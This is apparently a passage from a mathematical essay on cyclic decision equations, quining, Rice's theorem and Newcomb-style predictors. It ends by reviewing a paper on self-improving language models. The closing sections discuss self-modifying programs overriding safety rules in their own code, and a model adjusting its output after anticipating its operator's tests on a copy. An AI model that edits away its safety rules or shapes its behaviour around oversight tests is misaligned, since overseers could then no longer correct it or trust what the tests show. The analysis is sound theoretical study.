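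A gate can easily meet either guarantee alone, by rejecting every change to be sound or approving every change to be complete. A more useful gate approves a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement. This gate is sound but misses infinitely many improvements, because proving that J(p) = 0 may require proving that p never halts.

Time limits restore both guarantees, but for a different score. In the third theorem, an output counts only if the program returns it within T steps. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a search program can try them all and return an improvement whenever there is one. The earlier construction fails here because q would have to run the whole search, which takes more than T steps, so q would score 0.

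Improving the time-limited score can still make the programs worse. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates in which this happens. With ten tasks, the first version solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program solve one more task immediately and give a wrong answer on another that it used to solve slowly. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program solves has fallen from ten to five. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score approves every update. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate, and retesting them with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

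## Whether cyclic decision equations are unavoidable

A cyclic decision equation has the agent's action on both sides. The examples so far came from Newcomb's problem and from games between programs, so one might suspect that such equations are a product of strange examples. Kosoy, in a comment on *Identity and quining in UDT*, admits that the anti-Newcomb problem was "semi-artificial", with no realistic situation behind it. The argument that the equations arise more widely has three premises:

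1. The agent is a program, and other programs can process its code as data.
2. Some part of the world computes a forecast of the agent's action from this code, and the payoff depends on the forecast.
3. The agent takes the forecast into account when it chooses.

Let e be the agent's code, P the predictor and D the rule by which the agent responds to a forecast. The agent's action is then a = D(P(e)). If the forecast is correct, P(e) = a, and so

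a = D(a).

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, gives a reason to accept the premises. Such an agent has to treat itself as one more physical system, which other parts of the environment can examine and change. If it were outside the environment, it could model the environment in every detail and would never have to think about itself.

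A decision equation is cyclic only if the forecast depends on the agent's action, so self-reference alone is not enough. Suppose P(e) is the length of the agent's source code, and the payoff depends on that length. The agent can compute its own length by quining and respond to it. The code e then appears on both sides of φ_e(y) ≃ D(P(e)), but the action appears only on the left, so we can calculate it directly.

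### What the recursion theorem adds

A skeptic could object that the third premise describes an impossible program, one that contains a calculation about its own finished text. Kleene's theorem answers this. Take any computable predictor P and any computable rule D, and let f(x,y) ≃ D(P(x),y), where y is whatever else the agent observes. Some program e then satisfies

φ_e(y) ≃ D(P(e),y) for every y.

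Neither P nor D mentions e. Before the agent exists, one person could write the predictor and another the rule, and a compiler could produce e from the two texts. A thought experiment therefore doesn't have to stipulate that the agent "knows itself". If the predictor's text also depends on the agent's text, Smullyan's theorem about two programs provides both texts.

The theorem does not guarantee that P is right about e, or that e returns anything. Both depend on how P works.

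### Three agents and a predictor that runs them

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the predictor finds out what an agent does by running it:

```
P(x):            return the output of program x

ignoring agent:  return 1
copying agent:   me := own text, computed by quining;  return P(me)
opposing agent:  me := own text, computed by quining;  return 1 - P(me)
```

The ignoring agent's equation is a = 1, which has one solution. P runs this agent and correctly returns 1. The copying agent's equation is a = a, which both actions solve, and the opposing agent's is a = 1 − a, which has no solution. Neither of these two agents ever returns, because each runs its own code through P, like the earlier programs built from the transformations I and R. Watching the two runs would not reveal which equation has two solutions and which has none.

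Now let P run an agent for at most a million steps and forecast 0 if the agent has not finished. A simulated copying agent cannot finish in time, because it would have to complete its own million-step simulation first. P therefore forecasts 0, and the real copying agent returns 0. The opposing agent gets the same forecast and returns 1.

| Agent | Equation for a correct forecast | Solutions | P has no time limit | P gives up and forecasts 0 |
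|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignoring | a = 1 | 1 | returns 1, forecast correct | returns 1, forecast correct |
| copying | a = a | 0 and 1 | never returns | returns 0, forecast correct |
| opposing | a = 1 − a | none | never returns | returns 1, forecast wrong |

If P forecast 1 after giving up, the copying agent would return 1, and the forecast would again be correct. The equation allows both actions, and an arbitrary detail of the predictor determines which one the agent takes. The equation for two copies of DupocBot also has two solutions, but there the search for a proof of cooperation determines the outcome.

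### A run that halts contains no cycle

If a program halts, we can list its steps in order, and each step depends only on earlier ones. For example, when the copying agent runs with the time-limited predictor, P reaches its time limit and forecasts 0, and then the agent returns 0. This seems to imply that cyclic equations describe only agents that never act, and so have nothing to do with real decisions.

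An equation can have the same quantity on both sides even if solving it involves no circular computation. For example, x = 6 − x has x on both sides, and we find x = 3 in two steps. Similarly, the proof-searching agent in Newcomb's problem finishes its search without running the world program, and the world program then runs the agent twice. This computation isn't circular, but the facts about what the programs return form a cycle. The agent takes only box 2 because the payoff is $1,000,000 if it does so, and the payoff is $1,000,000 because the agent takes only box 2.

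The objection is therefore right about execution, and it limits what "unavoidable" can mean. An observer can find out what the agent does by running the program and waiting, without ever needing the equation. The agent cannot use this method on itself, because it would have to finish running before it started to choose.

### Existence and frequency

The recursion theorem proves that for every predictor and every rule there is a suitable agent. It gives no reason to think such agents are common. Most programs do ordinary tasks, such as sorting lists or drawing windows on a screen, and nobody's payoff depends on a prediction of what they will do.

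To judge how often cyclic decision equations arise, we have to look at the situations that agents meet. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people can, to some extent, reason about how others predict them. In the comments on Kosoy's post, Dai describes two AI systems from different civilizations that meet in space and must each decide whether to build up arms. If only one does, it can conquer the other, but if both do, they waste resources on a stalemate. This exotic case has the same structure as any conflict in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. The equations therefore seem to arise outside Newcomb's problem too, though nobody has measured how often they matter.

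### Predictors that never see the code

People predict each other from faces, reputations and past behavior, without any source code. The second premise, taken literally, is false in these cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares let their predictor use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, so they do not require code. They illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in exchange for $1,000, which the traveler would withdraw there. The driver cannot enforce the payment, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Death would be as bad for the traveler as losing $1,000,000.

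A traveler who considers only the effects of paying has no reason to pay once in the city. A traveler who foresees this cannot honestly promise the money, so the driver will probably leave. The driver looks only at the traveler's face, but it shows what the traveler expects to do, and this expectation depends on how the traveler will decide.

The dependence can be very weak and still matter. Suppose the driver reads both kinds of traveler correctly with probability q. A traveler who would pay loses on average

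1,000q + 1,000,000(1 − q),

and one who would not pay loses 1,000,000q. With q = 0.99, these are $10,990 and $990,000. Paying is better whenever q is above about 0.5003, so a driver who did only slightly better than a coin toss would be good enough.

Not all evidence about an agent has this effect. In the smoking lesion problem, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a defect in an artery makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without the defect. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent. Smokers get cancer far more often than others, so the choice to smoke is good evidence of cancer. But the agent would have the same artery however it reasoned, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it should smoke. Likewise, if a predictor looked only at arteries, the agent could treat the forecast as a fixed fact, and its equation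 would not be cyclic.

The second premise should therefore require that the forecast depend on how the agent decides, whether or not the predictor ever reads a program. The argument then covers more cases but is less precise, because "P computes the forecast from e" has an exact definition, while nobody has a general account of the dependence that distinguishes the driver from the artery.

### Different texts and Rice's theorem

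To take a forecast into account, an agent has to find out which parts of the world depend on its decision. The simplest method is to search the world program for its own text. CliqueBot does much the same when it checks whether its opponent's source code matches its own, and renaming a variable makes the check fail. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* finds the same weakness in a program that accepts only successors with its own source code, and calls such a program "too sensitive to implementation details".

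The world may also contain no copy of the agent's text. A comment on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction and the action come from programs whose texts differ from the agent's. As with Nesov's agent2(), the agent has to prove that these programs return the same value as its own.

No general test can find all such connections. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. To derive it from Rogers' theorem, take any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack:

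1. Suppose a test decides the property for every program. Choose a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it.
2. Let T(x) be b if the test finds that x has the property, and a if it finds that x lacks it.
3. By Rogers' theorem, some program e computes the same function as T(e).
4. If the test finds that e has the property, e behaves like b, which lacks it. If the test finds that e lacks the property, e behaves like a, which has it. The test is wrong about e in both cases.

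"Computes the same function as the agent" and "returns the same action as the agent on this input" are both properties of this kind, so no program can always determine whether an arbitrary piece of code matches the agent.

Rice's theorem rules out a single test that works for every program, but it does not prevent an agent from recognizing many of the programs it meets, for instance by proving that they match. The theorem also limits only what the agent can find out. Suppose an agent fails to recognize the program that makes the forecast, treats the contents of box 2 as fixed and takes both boxes. The forecast still matches its action, and the agent gets $1,000. The forecast depended on the agent's decision, but the agent did not take this into account, so its choice did not involve a cyclic equation.

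### Deciding as the designer

An agent can also do well without any of this knowledge. In Newcomb's problem, an ignoring agent that always takes only box 2 gets the million without reading its own code or the world's.

But someone had to choose that program, and for its designer the problem is an ordinary maximization. The designer works out what each program x does and what P forecasts for it, then picks the x with the highest payoff. The designer can vary x freely, so nothing appears on both sides of the equation. The same applies to an agent that can bind itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist, who normally takes both boxes, would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one if it took effect before the prediction. They object that such commitments require foresight and may use up resources.

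Kosoy's proposal in *Identity and quining in UDT* is to build the designer's position into the agent. A *precursor*, which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, produces a *successor*, which has to act. Standard UDT asks what would follow if the agent's own program had a certain policy. In most of Kosoy's versions, the successor asks instead what would follow if the precursor had produced a certain kind of program:

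| What the agent supposes when it evaluates an option | Uses quining | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| this program follows policy π (standard UDT) | yes | counts every copy, whatever its origin |
| the precursor's product follows policy π | no | a connection with other agents that use this rule can return |
| the precursor produced a table with an output for every input | no | the table is astronomically large |
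| the precursor produced program π | no | the search may never end |
| the same, with a time limit on the search | no | the agent ignores its actual input while it searches |
| the precursor produced some program that begins "if the input is x, return y" | no | ignores what the agent would do on other inputs |
| the precursor produced this program with that line added at the front | yes | requires the source code again |

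Two of these versions avoid quining but still run into a cycle. One cycle arises when the agent reasons about policies. Suppose the predictor in the anti-Newcomb problem simulates an agent that uses this same rule. Kosoy wants the successor to take both boxes, because the precursor cannot change the simulation. But a successor with enough computing power may infer that the precursor's product probably uses the same rule as the simulated agent. If the product takes one box, then the simulated agent probably does too, and for some settings the successor takes one box.

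The other appears when the agent searches over programs. The best program π may be one that follows this same rule. To evaluate it, the successor has to start the same search inside the first. Kosoy stops this with a time limit, much as the time limit on P stopped the regress of the copying agent.

The version that looks at a single input avoids this trouble, but it does badly in problems like Dai's coin toss, where the agent has to consider what it would have received if the coin had landed tails. To fix this, Kosoy brings back quining, so that successors with different inputs take each other into account.

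Readers raised two further difficulties. The first was that an agent that identifies itself by its origin might fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. Kosoy answered that two agents with matching precursors would cooperate, because the output of one precursor determines the output of the other. If the copy came about by coincidence, Kosoy thought the precursor might have no reason to want cooperation. Dai raised the second difficulty, that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn its actual output. The successor would then have to reason from suppositions it knew to be false. Kosoy tentatively suggested estimating payoffs with only as much computing power as the precursor had, and using the rest to compare more options.

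A human programmer could hardly write a formal model of themselves into an agent, as Kosoy acknowledges, so the precursor would have to be something more generic. The designer's position avoids the cycle only while the relevant predictors don't forecast what the designer will build. If one does, and the designer takes this into account, the designer's own choice appears on both sides of the equation.

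### Agents that do not know their source code

Kosoy later returned to quining in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, written with Appel, which develops a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe both the physical world and the outputs of programs. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains how such an agent locates itself. In this theory, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on what the program returned. For example, an agent that may see a red room and then raise its left or right hand considers its own source code with the input "red room" and imagines each of the two outputs in turn. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if and only if it describes different physical worlds for the two outputs.

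To name the program in question, the agent needs its own source code, which Kosoy says it can always get by quining. It starts with many possible connections between programs and physical events and uses its observations to narrow them down, rather than searching the world for a matching text. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because the agent forms beliefs about which programs are running without having a general procedure that settles the question. If a program never halts, the agent remains uncertain about that program's output forever.

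Kosoy also points out that "use your own source code" does not specify a single program. Different programs can apply the same rule to their own source code and still return different actions, as a short agent and a padded one do when the rule depends on length. A theory that relies on quining is therefore ambiguous, since it can prescribe different actions to different programs. Kosoy suggests that this ambiguity might help in the anti-Newcomb problem. If the predictor simulates one UDT program, a UDT program built from a different quine might do as well as an agent that simply takes both boxes.

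Humans cannot quine themselves. Counting all beings with the same memories and experiences as copies of a person doesn't solve this, because two such beings could still differ in some hidden mechanism that makes one of them defect. Kosoy's answer is that a person who wants advice can follow a written procedure that contains its own text. The person then carries out an agent that knows its own code and has the person's beliefs and goals. If we only want to describe how well someone decides, we need to know their source code, but they don't.

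This works as long as the person actually follows the procedure. The driver in the desert is trying to predict the traveler, so a traveler who might abandon the procedure in the city cannot rely on what the procedure would do. The traveler does not seem to need the complete text to decide, though. It is enough to know that the driver's judgment depends on whether the traveler will pay.

An agent might also learn its code from its own behavior. *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that repeatedly guesses its own source code. It sees only its past guesses, not whether they were right. For each candidate program, it calculates how likely that candidate would have been to make those guesses, then combines this with a preference for short programs.

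The first guess is usually a simple program that ignores its history and guesses at random. Other candidates rise in the ranking after about five guesses. One of them is nearly correct, but treats the past guesses as independent. It ranks above the correct program for about the first seven guesses and below it after that. In 100 test runs, the program almost always guessed its own code within 15 rounds. Chandra and colleagues call it a "gauguine", after the painter Paul Gauguin.

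The method depends on a grammar, built into the program, that generates all the candidates, including the right one. Chandra and colleagues defend this by arguing that any learner must start with some grammar, and that theirs also generates many other programs. Still, a system whose code lay outside its grammar could never guess that code correctly. A system also can't use past outputs to distinguish two programs that always behave alike. An agent that wants to know what depends on its action may not need to distinguish them, since a copy whose code is written differently returns the same action.

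### The version of the claim that survives

Not every agent faces a cyclic decision equation. Some agents meet no predictor, some meet predictors that use only evidence like the artery, and some ignore the forecast. But if something that affects the payoff depends on the output of an agent's decision procedure, and the procedure takes this dependence into account, then a correct explanation of the agent's choice has that output on both sides. This holds even if the agent doesn't know its source code or the predictor is imperfect, and it also applies to a traveler who needs a ride.

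An agent can avoid the equation by following a fixed instruction, like the program that always takes only box 2. This works well when the designer knows in advance which problem the agent will face. An agent built for many unfamiliar situations would need an instruction for each, and Kosoy's table of outputs shows how quickly such a list becomes unmanageable. If the agent instead works out its response when it meets a predictor, it has to consider how the forecast depends on what it is about to do. In that sense, the equation is unavoidable for a general-purpose agent meant to do well among predictors. The equation may have several solutions or none, so the agent may still fail to find a good action.

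### Self-reference in language models

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the recursion theorem to language models. They argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation, an ability that they call introspection. Their formal model is a program that computes its own code and repeats four steps:

1. Simulate this code for at most T steps and record the run.
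2. Evaluate the record.
3. Modify the code in light of the evaluation.
4. Output the new code, which runs next.

The limit T guarantees that the simulation finishes, but it also means that the record never shows the program finishing. As with the copying agent, the simulated run stops during its own simulation, before it evaluates or modifies anything.

Zhang and colleagues also make a small error in applying the theorem. They use Rogers' version, which provides a program that *behaves like* its modified version, but their description requires one that *outputs* the modified text. Kleene's version provides such a program, so the construction is easy to repair.

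They then state three main theorems:

- **Completeness.** A program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications.
- **Necessity.** A system that can compute and carry out any edit to its own code must contain a description of itself and a mechanism that expands it, as a quine does.
- **Limits of foresight.** No program can decide for every proposed successor whether it meets a given standard of performance. This follows from Rice's theorem.

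The completeness theorem seems too strong. By the paper's definition, a program's code determines its successor, so each program has only one possible series of modifications. A program whose modification step changes nothing stays the same forever. The proof avoids this by replacing the modification step, first with one that goes through all possible texts and then with one that outputs the desired text. This shows only that for any given code, some modification step leads to it, which is a much weaker claim. The same problem affects a corollary that no safety rule written into a program's code is safe from the program's own modifications. A program that never edits the rule will keep it. The corollary is more plausible as a warning that such a rule is only as reliable as the code that decides on edits.

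The necessity theorem assumes *self-containment*, meaning that the system does not receive its own code from outside, and *directedness*, meaning that the system itself computes each edit. It depends mostly on self-containment. Zhang and colleagues accept that a program that opens its own source file can edit any part of it without containing a description of itself, but they reply that such a program depends on its surroundings and is not autonomous. The gauguine is a harder case because it works out its own code from a grammar and a record of its guesses, with no stored description of itself. However, it succeeds only with high probability, and the theorem concerns systems that can always produce their code.

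None of the theorems shows that a current language model has this kind of introspection, and Zhang and colleagues say so. A model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, take up far more space than the text it can process at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or change them. Programs built around a model can rewrite the code that calls it, but this doesn't change the model.

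The self-knowledge experiments that Zhang and colleagues review also gave conflicting results. One found that a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior. Another, which covered 21 models, found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

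A language model could face a cyclic decision equation without meeting their standard. The company that runs the model has its weights, so it can test a second copy on the same input before deciding how to use the first. If the model takes this test into account when it chooses its output, its decision depends on the test's result, which in turn depends on how the model decides. The model does not have to read its own weights for this.
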